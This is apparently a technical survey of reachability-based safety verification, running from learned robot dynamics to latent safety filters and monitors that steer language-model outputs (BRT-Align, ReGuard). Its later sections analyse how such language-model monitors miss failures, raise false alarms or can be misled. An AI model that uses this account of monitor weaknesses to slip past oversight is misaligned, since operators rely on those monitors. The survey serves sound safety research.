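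The drone experiment used three state variables, a model trained on 1,000 transitions, and two cylindrical obstacles. The drone's policy was also unsafe. The backward tube underestimated the number of safe starting states, so its errors were cautious.

These systems were easy to learn because the state was only a position and the policy commanded the velocity directly. Gupta and Hwang describe their tubes as exact, but they computed them on a grid, which can introduce errors of either sign. Among later methods, Rober and colleagues' linear programs give guaranteed outer bounds when the dynamics are known, and DeepReach and its successors can handle more variables than a grid. The error box has been harder to improve because its weakness lies in the data.

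### What the error box assumes about unvisited states

If prediction errors follow a normal distribution, 99.7% of them fall within 3σ, but a trajectory involves many predictions. With two state variables, 100 steps and independent errors, there is a 42% chance that at least one error falls outside this bound. An error slightly outside it will rarely cause a collision, but the proof no longer covers that run.

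A more serious problem is that the validation data come from places the robot has been. A robot that has learned to avoid obstacles collects little data near their edges, where a backward tube starts. If friction is different there, σ will not reflect it. Gupta and Hwang mention that biased sampling can make the model inaccurate, and assume the engineer can find error bounds that apply in every state.

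Suppose no recorded run of the cart includes braking at speed 2. The model with the overly strong brakes then fits the validation data perfectly, so σ is zero and the error box has no width. The backward set is empty again, and adding more records from the same runs would not change this.

To say anything about unvisited states, the engineer has to know how quickly the dynamics can change from one state to another. Suppose that, for a fixed action, moving the current state by a distance r moves the next state by at most Lr, in both the model and reality. The number L is called a *Lipschitz constant*. At a distance r from a recorded transition with the same action, the model's error is then at most

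error at the recorded state + 2Lr

This bound grows quickly. With L = 1 and a record 0.1 units away, it allows an error of 0.2, almost 60 times the 3σ limit for the ground robot's least accurate model. The engineer also has to get L from a source other than the samples, such as the robot's physics, because a finite set of samples can always miss a sudden change between two of them.

Marzari and colleagues treat verifying whole trajectories as a reachability problem when the dynamics are known or "can be conservatively approximated". A box fitted to validation data is conservative only if the unvisited states behave like the visited ones.

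### Working backward with probabilities

The cart's recursion for φ also applies to continuous states, but the average becomes an integral over infinitely many next states. Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, replace the continuous system with a finite table whose probabilities come from samples. They assume that

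x′ = f(x, u) + w

where u is the control and w is random noise. They do not need a formula for f or for the distribution of w, as long as they can sample both and know a Lipschitz constant for f. Their method builds a new policy that reaches a goal and avoids unsafe states. It works as follows:

1. Divide the state space into regions.
2. For each pair of regions, check whether every state in the first has a control that takes it to the second when there is no noise. In other words, the first region must lie inside the open-loop backward reachable set of the second.
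3. Sample the noise, and use the samples to bound the probability of ending up in each region when the controller aims for a particular one.
4. Work backward from the goal to find the best region to aim for from each region.

The second step uses the Lipschitz constant, L. Suppose L = 2 and a simulated control takes the state x to a point 0.1 units inside the edge of the target region. The same control then takes every state within 0.05 units of x into the target. Together, these neighbourhoods form an inner approximation of the backward set. Missing data can shrink this approximation but cannot add states from which the target is unreachable. If the neighbourhoods cover the whole first region, the controller can always aim for the target from there. If they leave gaps, the algorithm can enlarge the target up to a set limit.

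For the third step, Nazeri and colleagues shift the target by each of up to 10,000 noise samples. They count how often the shifted target lies entirely within a given region and how often it touches that region. They then use these counts and a standard formula for sampling error to compute lower and upper bounds on the probability of each transition.

The backward recursion then assumes the worst probabilities within these bounds:

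W(i) = max over j, min over p, of the sum of p(m) · W(m) over all regions m

Here W(i) is the guaranteed probability of reaching the goal safely from region i, j is the region to aim for, and p is any set of probabilities that the bounds allow. W is 1 in the goal and 0 in unsafe regions. With 95% confidence in the sampling, the real system reaches the goal safely from region i with probability at least W(i).

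The confidence level has to hold for every transition in the table at once, which widens the bounds. Suppose the table has a million transitions and one of them never occurs in 10,000 samples. By the method's formula, its probability could be as high as about 0.18% per step. Over 30 steps, an event that nobody has observed could then have a probability of 5%.

Nazeri and colleagues tested the method on a pendulum, a damped oscillator and a car-parking problem. In the car-parking problem, the new sampling bounds gave better guarantees than an earlier technique when both used the same 10,000 samples. Nazeri and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of data needed limits the method to systems with few variables. The noise must also be independent from one step to the next, so the method would not cover a cart whose brakes stay broken.

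A *Bayesian neural network* also attaches probabilities to a learned model, by using a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. One state and action then give a spread of predicted next states, and the analyst can average φ over that spread. However, the true dynamics do not change from step to step, so a recursion that draws new weights at every step wrongly treats one lasting error as a series of independent errors. For the cart at (4,1), if the brakes are either sound or broken for the entire run, this would be like reporting a risk of 1% when the true risk is 10%. The analyst can avoid this mistake by running the whole recursion with one set of weights at a time and averaging the results.

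### Safety values learned from experience

Reinforcement learning can also estimate a safety value without a model, by using recorded transitions in place of f. Fisac and colleagues made this practical in 2019 by adding a discount to the recursion for the worst margin. For a fixed policy, their update is

V(s) = (1 − γ)ℓ(s) + γ · min{ℓ(s), V(s′)}

where ℓ is the present margin, s′ is the next state, and the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. The discount makes each update a contraction that shrinks errors by at least the factor γ.

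The discount can change which states count as safe. To see how, give the cart the margin ℓ = 5.5 − p, so that the margin is −0.5 in a crash, and set γ = 0.9:

| State | Steps to the crash | No discount | Fisac and colleagues | El-Hajj and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5,2) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.40 | −0.45 |
| (3,2) | 2 | −0.5 | −0.11 | −0.41 |
| (1,1) | 3 | −0.5 | 0.35 | −0.36 |
| (0,0) | 4 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.33 |

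The 2019 formula gives positive values, which mean safe, to four of the cart's seven failing states, those three or four steps from a crash. Setting γ to 0.99 corrects all four, but each update is then only guaranteed to remove 1% of the error.

The last column uses a different discount from El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*. In its simplest form, it is

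V(s) = min{ℓ(s), γV(s′)}

Multiplying a negative number by γ leaves it negative, so a future crash always gives a negative value. El-Hajj and colleagues prove that the continuous-time version of this update converges to a single function, and that this function solves a discounted Hamilton–Jacobi equation.

They tested it on a car that moves at constant speed and has to steer around a circular region. The edge of the unsafe set found by their trained network closely matched the one from a grid solver without discounting. The training used simulations from known dynamics, so this was not yet learning without a model. They also leave open whether the updates still converge when a network approximates the values.

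The new discount makes distant failures hard to detect. At the rate used in the test, a crash five seconds ahead counts for 0.7% of its full size. Over an unlimited horizon, safe states have a value of exactly zero, because discounting shrinks any positive margin towards zero. The network therefore has to distinguish zero from values slightly below it, and a small fitting error could make an unsafe state look safe.

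Random dynamics cause a further problem for all these formulas. With unreliable brakes, a cart at (5,1) keeps a margin of 0.5 nine times out of ten and crashes with a margin of −0.5 otherwise. The average is 0.4, which looks safe despite the 10% risk of a crash. The same problem limits *reachability-constrained reinforcement learning*, introduced in 2022, which learns the worst violation ahead under a policy and then maximises reward while keeping that violation at zero wherever possible. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) point out in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this method applies only to deterministic environments and policies.

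Their alternative, RESPO, learns the probability of a violation with the recursion used for the cart's unreliable brakes. Where the safest policy would avoid violations, RESPO maximises reward. Where it could not, RESPO minimises the sum of future violations, and in between it weights the two aims by the probability φ* of a violation under the safest policy:

maximise (1 − φ*) · expected reward − φ* · expected sum of violations

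Using the sum matters because an agent that is judged only on its worst violation can repeat smaller ones without any penalty.

Learning φ is difficult partly because the recursion can have more than one solution. A cart standing at (4,0) stays there, so the equation only requires φ(4,0) to equal itself, and any number satisfies that. A backward calculation that starts with φ = 0 outside the crash gets the right answer, but a network that starts from other values may not.

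Ganai and colleagues prove that their training converges to a locally optimal policy and report few or no violations in several simulated robot environments. Neither result bounds the probability of a crash. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* lists results for up to 76 state variables for RESPO and 112 for reachability-constrained learning, far more than a grid can handle. The methods can be trained on systems this large, but nobody has verified the learned values. Five of the seven model-free methods in the survey's overview assume deterministic dynamics.

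A backward set can also be estimated from recorded failures. *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments* describes an agent that moved around a 10 × 10 grid with a moving obstacle for 4,000 episodes. The researchers labelled the states that occurred within two steps of a collision and trained a classifier to recognise similar states in new grids. It was right 92% of the time. But the labels depend on which collisions occurred in those episodes, so the classifier learned to treat a state as safe if it could have led to a collision but never did.

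### Wind, and a position known only roughly

An engineer who can bound a disturbance does not need its probabilities. They can treat it as the pursuer in the aircraft game and plan for the worst case within those bounds. The resulting guarantee fails if the bounds are wrong or if something outside the model goes wrong.

In *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, Paudel and Borquez (2026) simulated a quadrotor in wind that could accelerate it by up to 0.5 m/s² in each direction. They computed the backward tube of an obstacle against the worst such wind and used it as a *safety filter*, which lets an ordinary controller fly the quadrotor but overrides that controller near the edge of the tube. The quadrotor still hit the obstacle in 70.8% of 2,000 flights. The tube accounted for the wind but assumed that the filter would receive the quadrotor's exact position, when it received only an estimate from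 noisy measurements.

An error in the measured state can hide a danger and also change the action. A cart at (4,1) brakes and stops in time, but if its sensor reports position 3 instead, the policy accelerates and the cart hits the wall.

Robots usually estimate their state with a filter such as the *Kalman filter*, which combines predicted motion with new measurements. The filter produces an estimate and a *covariance*, a matrix describing how uncertain the estimate is. Paudel and Borquez run the backward calculation on the estimate and covariance together, which they call the belief state. They make two changes to the Hamilton–Jacobi game.

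The first concerns surprises. Each measurement differs somewhat from what the filter expected, and this difference moves the estimate. Paudel and Borquez let an adversary choose the difference, up to κ standard deviations. They also enlarge the obstacle by

κ · √λ

where λ is the largest variance of the position estimate in any direction. With an uncertainty of 0.2 m and κ = 3, the obstacle grows by 0.6 m on every side. The tube then accounts for how the uncertainty will change along the way, as well as for its present size.

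If the value is positive, the true position in two dimensions is outside the obstacle at that moment with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−κ²/2). This lower bound is 98.9% for κ = 3 and 86.5% for κ = 2. It applies to each moment separately, not to a whole flight, because a 1.1% risk at each of many moments could add up to a large one. It also assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution with the covariance the filter computes.

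Paudel and Borquez compared their method with simpler filters in three simulations. These are the collision rates for κ = 3:

| Safety filter | Aircraft pursuit game | Quadrotor in wind | Car with a position beacon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 100% | 93.4% |
| Tube that assumes an exact position | 26.9% | 70.8% | 61.3% |
| The same, with a margin for typical uncertainty | 8.5% | 0.2% | 0.15% |
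| The same, with a margin for the largest uncertainty | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tube for the belief state | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |

(The pursuit figures are for a medium level of initial uncertainty.)

In the pursuit game, corrections to the estimate used up the fixed margins during the encounter. The belief-state tube allowed for these corrections and did much better, but its filter intervened in almost every run. For the quadrotor, the tube had only a small advantage over a fixed margin because the uncertainty stayed constant throughout the flight. A fixed margin with κ = 2 also prevented every collision and kept a similar distance from the obstacle.

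The car is a better test of the idea because its measurements got worse as it drove away from the beacon. A fixed margin large enough for the worst uncertainty kept the car 1.14 m from the obstacle on average. The belief-state filter kept it 0.70 m away and needed 36% less steering correction.

Paudel and Borquez trained neural networks to represent these tubes, so the theoretical guarantee does not fully apply. In a simplified version of the pursuit game that they could also solve on a grid, the network labelled between 4% and 9% of the unsafe set as safe.

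Their method looks for the best possible control and does not check a given policy. To check a policy, they point to RoVer-CoRe, by Lin, Pinto and Bansal, which combines the controller, sensor model and estimator into one closed loop that standard reachability tools can verify.

Tracking the uncertainty also adds state variables. For n estimated variables, the covariance adds n(n + 1)/2 more, so the car's three variables become nine, and a system with six would have 27.

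## Robots that see through cameras and language models: backward sets in learned representations

All the systems discussed so far had state variables that an engineer could name, even when the dynamics were uncertain. But nobody can write down a useful state for a robot lifting an open bag of sweets, because it would have to include every fold of the bag and the position of every sweet, most of which the cameras cannot see. Researchers have therefore moved the backward calculation into the *latent space* of a neural network, where a list of numbers computed by the network replaces the state. They did this first for robots with cameras and then for language models.

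### A robot that must not spill

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a *latent safety filter* from three learned parts:

- A *world model* takes the place of f. Its encoder turns camera images into a latent state z, and a second network predicts the next latent state from the current one and the robot's action.
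- A classifier ℓ(z), negative for failures, takes the place of the signed distance to the unsafe set. For the bag of sweets, the lead author looked through 1,300 recorded trajectories and marked the frame in which each spill began, which took about two and a half hours.
- A value function V estimates the worst future margin. Reinforcement learning fits it with the discounted update of Fisac and colleagues, except that the robot now chooses the action with the highest average value over the predicted next states.

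V is trained on *imagined* trajectories, which the world model generates, so the robot does not spill anything during this stage. Each one starts from a real recorded image. In the simplest experiment, each trajectory stops after 25 steps because predictions drift further from the recorded data the longer they run.

Because the update assumes the best action, the states with V < 0 approximate the unavoidable tube. Like the quadrotor's safety filter, this one overrides another controller only near the edge of the tube. It does so when the predicted result of a proposed action has a value below a small threshold.

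These dynamics are deterministic only if the world model is. The model for the bag of sweets gives a single next state. The models in the simulated experiments give a random next state, so the update averages over the possibilities. As with the cart's unreliable brakes, an average can hide a small chance of a crash. Nakamura and colleagues mention taking the worst of several samples as a more cautious alternative.

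### Comparison with a grid

To measure how much accuracy the learned parts lose, Nakamura and colleagues used a simulated car that moves at constant speed and must steer around a circle. The true state has three variables, so a grid solver could supply the correct set. The filter received only the car's heading and an overhead image, which the encoder turned into 544 numbers. The researchers also trained a value function on the true state with the same reinforcement learning software.

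| | Value from images | Value from the true state |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe states labelled safe (share of all states) | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| Safe states labelled unsafe (share of all states) | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Runs kept safe, from 250 starts that the grid solution can save | 240 | 246 |

The image-based value made more errors overall but fewer dangerous ones. About 22% of all states are unsafe, so it missed 1.4% of the unsafe set, compared with 5% for the value trained on the true state. That is very good for a filter that never received the car's position. But the world model was trained on 2,000 trajectories of random driving in a square two metres wide, far denser coverage than a robot arm would normally have.

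They then retrained the world model on data in which the car never turned right. The new filter labelled states unsafe if the car needed a right turn to escape. The missing right turns made the unsafe set too large, which is less harmful than making it too small.

### Blocks and Skittles

In a simulated manipulation task, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over, though it was allowed to touch and tilt them. In one failure, the value function turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, and the classifier detected the fallen blocks at step 28.

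Over 50 runs, the filter reduced an existing controller's failures from 18 to 10 and increased its successes from 32 to 40. A competing filter, which intervenes when the estimated risk of a violation exceeds a chosen limit, reduced failures to 14 at one limit. A stricter limit reduced them to 11, but the robot then did not finish 35 of the 50 runs.

The experiment on a real robot arm used an open bag of Skittles. Nakamura and colleagues deliberately trained a poor controller by demonstrating a bad grip on a bag sealed on the inside. This controller spilled Skittles from an open bag in 11 of 15 runs, often most of the bag. With the filter, it spilled in four, and three of those spills were a single Skittle. A well-trained controller dropped one Skittle in 15 runs, with or without the filter.

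The filter still worked when Nakamura and colleagues changed the colour of the Skittles bag or covered the table with a black cloth. It failed with bags of Classic and Peanut M&Ms, which are stiffer. They suspect that the encoder represented the new bags as similar to the old ones, but the transition network had not been trained on how the new bags move. If so, the failure came from f, as it did for the cart whose brakes the analyst had modelled incorrectly.

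The paper states that the method has no formal guarantees, because the world model, the classifier and the value function can all be wrong. Even a perfect solution of the latent equation would describe only the outcomes the world model predicts, which may differ from the real ones.

### When the imagined car jumps out of the obstacle

A world model can be most misleading about failures that are rare or absent in its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which the training data contain no car entering a certain forbidden rectangle. When the model simulates a car driving in, the next predicted image shows the car in a safe place elsewhere. A backward reachability calculation on this model therefore classifies driving into the rectangle as harmless.

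Their filter, UNISafe, adds such doubtful predictions to the unsafe set. They train several networks to predict the next latent state and measure how much the predictions disagree. If u is the disagreement and ε a limit, the new margin is

min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}, with κ a positive constant

so any transition with u above ε counts as a failure. The backward calculation then also avoids states that lead to doubtful predictions later.

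In a test where the training data contained no failures, the value function correctly identified 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. Raising ε by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states it identified to 43%. Seo and colleagues choose ε with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that sets a limit from the values seen in held-out data. This guarantees that familiar transitions rarely exceed the limit, which bounds the false alarms but not the number of wrong predictions that go undetected.

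They also simulated a robot arm pulling the middle block out of a stack of three, from 1,000 random starts:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

The original filter's improvement is smaller here than in the 50-run block test, but this estimate is better because the sample is much larger. UNISafe halved the failures by overriding five times as many actions.

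Disagreement between networks reveals an error only if the networks make different errors. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, put a slippery patch on the simulated car's track that raised the car's speed by half. All the networks had learned from the same data, which didn't include the patch, so their disagreement stayed below the limit until the car crashed. A third approach, in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026), adjusts the filter's threshold when the value function disagrees with its training target. This also reacted too late, because the value function and the target came from the same wrong model.

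Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with the latent state that the encoder infers from the next image. They use recent errors to set a radius, and the filter acts on the lowest value within that radius of the predicted state. This resembles Gupta and Hwang's error box, except that the robot keeps measuring the errors as it moves.

They tested four filters in 480 runs on a real robot arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the world model received outdated images, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of the others. However, the method only reacts to large prediction errors, so it gives no warning if the first such error is the accident itself.

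Cao and Bansal's theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With the settings used on the real arm, the limit is 45% of time steps plus a term that shrinks as the run gets longer, and it holds with a probability of at least 75%. The theorem also assumes that new trajectories resemble the calibration data, but the filter's interventions can make them differ. Cao and Bansal say that they offer no formal safety guarantee.

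*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) trains an adversary, similar to the pursuer in the aircraft game, to change the predicted latent states as harmfully as it can within calibrated limits. The value function has to account for these changes. The result is only as reliable as the limits, which come from data.

### Generating text as a trajectory

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text so far. In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, Karnik and Bansal (2025) treat this process as a dynamical system whose unsafe set is harmful text. They describe their method, BRT-Align, as the first to apply reachability analysis to language model safety during text generation.

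The exact state is the model's cache of intermediate results for every token so far. It grows with each token, so they replace it with the *embedding* of the latest token, the list of numbers that represents it at the model's twentieth layer. They define the tube as

B = {z₀ : for every choice of controls u, some z_τ with τ ≤ T lies in the unsafe set}

where a control is a shift that someone adds to the embedding. This is the unavoidable tube. The value they actually train is the worst margin without any controls, so the states with V ≤ 0 form the closed-loop tube.

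The closed-loop tube is the right set for a monitor, but the completions that Karnik and Bansal call "inevitable" are inevitable only without steering.

Unlike the robot's world model, f is not an approximation, because the language model itself generates the trajectories. However, the latest embedding only approximates the full state. Two texts with nearly the same latest embedding can have different caches and may then continue differently, so the next embedding is not strictly a function of the current one.

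### Sampled tokens, fixed seeds and busy servers

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token and normally picks one at random. Almost any text then has some chance of following any prompt, so the may-set would contain nearly every prompt and the must-set almost none. Karnik and Bansal avoid this by assuming *greedy decoding*, in which the model always picks the most likely token.

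Fixing the random number generator's seed would also give one continuation per prompt, provided the state includes the generator's internal state. The backward set would then apply only to that seed, and a prompt that is safe with one seed may fail with another.

Neither choice makes the model fully deterministic on an ordinary server. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a large Qwen model, given the same prompt 1,000 times with greedy decoding, produced 80 distinct responses. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

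The cause was the number of other requests that the server processed at the same time. This load changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding and occasionally the most likely token. When the researchers made the order independent of the load, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test, this method took 1.6 to 2.1 times as long.

With greedy decoding and fixed arithmetic, anyone can find out whether a prompt leads to harmful text by letting the model finish and checking the response before showing it to the user. A learned value can only approximate that answer, but it is available early enough to save computation or change the response.

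### Training the warning

Karnik and Bansal defined the unsafe set with an existing classifier of offensive language, built on a network trained on about 58 million tweets. They set ℓ = 0.5 − c, where c is the classifier's probability that the text so far is offensive.

They collected responses from five open models, ranging from 1.5 to 20 billion parameters, using prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset about harmful requests. For each model they trained two versions of V, one using the discounted recursion with γ = 0.99 and the other labeling every state with the score of the finished response.

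The discount limits how early the first version can detect a coming failure. Suppose ℓ is 0.4 until an insult and −0.4 after it. The recursion then labels every state 69 or more tokens before the insult as safe, because it gives those states a positive value. The same effect made four of the cart's failing states look safe.

The two baselines also treat the language model as a dynamical system. SAP encloses the safe responses in a polytope, and RE-Control trains a value function and uses its gradient to shift the embedding. As monitors for Llama2-7b, both were useless:

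| Monitor | Offensive responses flagged | Harmless responses passed |
|---|---|---|
| SAP | 100% | 0.5% |
| RE-Control | 0% | 100% |
| BRT-Align, recursion | 98.5% | 75.0% |
| BRT-Align, final score | 96.0% | 84.0% |

False alarms are more common in use than this table suggests. The classifier labels about 14% of Llama2-7b's responses to the BeaverTails test prompts as offensive. At that rate, the recursive version would correctly flag 139 of 1,000 responses and wrongly flag 215.

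Karnik and Bansal say that it warns 7 to 10 tokens in advance, but their table gives the position of the first warning in the response, which averages between the 7th and the 12th token depending on the model. How much notice this gives depends on where the offensive words come. In one example, the warning comes partway through a made-up conversation with a footballer, well before the insult.

### Steering the embedding

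When V falls to a threshold or below, BRT-Align tries random shifts of the embedding up to a maximum size and applies the one with the highest value. These are the shares of responses that the classifier accepted:

| Model | SAP | RE-Control | BRT-Align, recursion | All prompts, no steering | All prompts, BRT-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 12% | 33% | 85% | 92.0% | 96.8% |
| Llama2-7b | 19% | 48% | 73% | 90.1% | 95.9% |
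| Ministral-8B | 22% | 38% | 69% | 92.5% | 96.6% |
| Falcon-7B | 30% | 17% | 54% | 96.1% | 97.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40% | 40% | 67% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

The first three columns of results cover only prompts that led to offensive text without steering, averaged over three datasets. On these, BRT-Align clearly beats both baselines. The improvement over all prompts is smaller than these results would suggest. Correcting two thirds of gpt-oss-20b's offensive responses would raise its share of inoffensive responses from 98.1% to about 99.4%, but it only reached 98.3%. Steering after false alarms may have made some harmless responses offensive, although the two sets of figures also average over different numbers of training runs.

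The shifts are not always small either. For Qwen2-1.5B, Karnik and Bansal allowed shifts of length up to 100, while the longest embedding they measured for that model had length 80. Steered responses were usually less closely related to the prompt. One response from Llama2-7b includes a question about how the reader would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm".

### Who decides what counts as failure

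The same classifier defined the unsafe set, supplied the training labels and evaluated the results, so the experiments cannot reveal its mistakes. It also detects only offensive language, so polite instructions for building a weapon would fall outside the unsafe set. On UltraSafety, a dataset of harmful instructions written to get past a model's safeguards, the classifier labelled 96% to 99.6% of the unsteered responses safe, which probably reflects its narrow definition of harm more than the safety of the responses. The method would work with another classifier, and Karnik and Bansal acknowledge that it needs broader definitions of harm.

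Each new definition of failure requires training a new value function for the robot. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) aims for safety filters that accept the requirement in words. Someone still has to establish that the filter's interpretation of those words matches what the user meant.

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) defines failure by what happens in the world. Its filter, ReGuard, protects language-model agents that drive a simulated car or fill a shopping basket. The margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge when driving, and the money left in the budget when shopping. A small language model estimates the safety value from the same description of the situation that the agent reads.

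When ReGuard chose every action, the car reached its goal in 77% of runs and failed in 19%. A filter with access to the true state reached the goal in 85% and failed in 13%. In the shopping test, ReGuard kept seven of eight baskets within budget, two more than the model it was built from. GPT-4o also kept seven within budget without any special training, so this test is too easy to be strong evidence for ReGuard.

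### What an early warning is worth

Karnik and Bansal do not claim a proof, but argue that even a simple monitor is useful because an operator can stop the response or pass it to a person before any harmful text appears. This is reasonable for a chatbot, where stopping is safe and a false alarm wastes a little time. At the rates estimated for Llama2-7b, however, three in five flagged responses would be harmless.

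It is also unclear what the value function detects. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi) reports three negative results for methods that try to predict harmful text or actions from a model's internal state. As the title indicates, such a readout may describe the prompt or the situation without revealing what the model will do next. BRT-Align's tests cannot rule this out. With greedy decoding each prompt has only one response, so the data never include the same prompt ending both well and badly. A monitor that had only learned to recognise provocative prompts could still score well, but it would be little help once the model samples its tokens.

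Stopping is also not always safe. As Pandya and colleagues point out, an agent can cause an accident by refusing to steer a car towards safety. In their driving tests, a monitor that checked only whether the next action would cause a collision raised the alarm too late, even when paired with a good recovery policy. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) also argues for looking several steps ahead. *BarrierSteer* (2026), by contrast, corrects a language model's hidden state using only its most recent change and does not predict the rest of the response.

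ReGuard looks further ahead but overestimates its ability to recover. It had approved 44% of the actions after which its recovery policy failed. It also needs a simulator that reports reliable outcomes during training, which does not exist for many of the tasks people give language-model agents.
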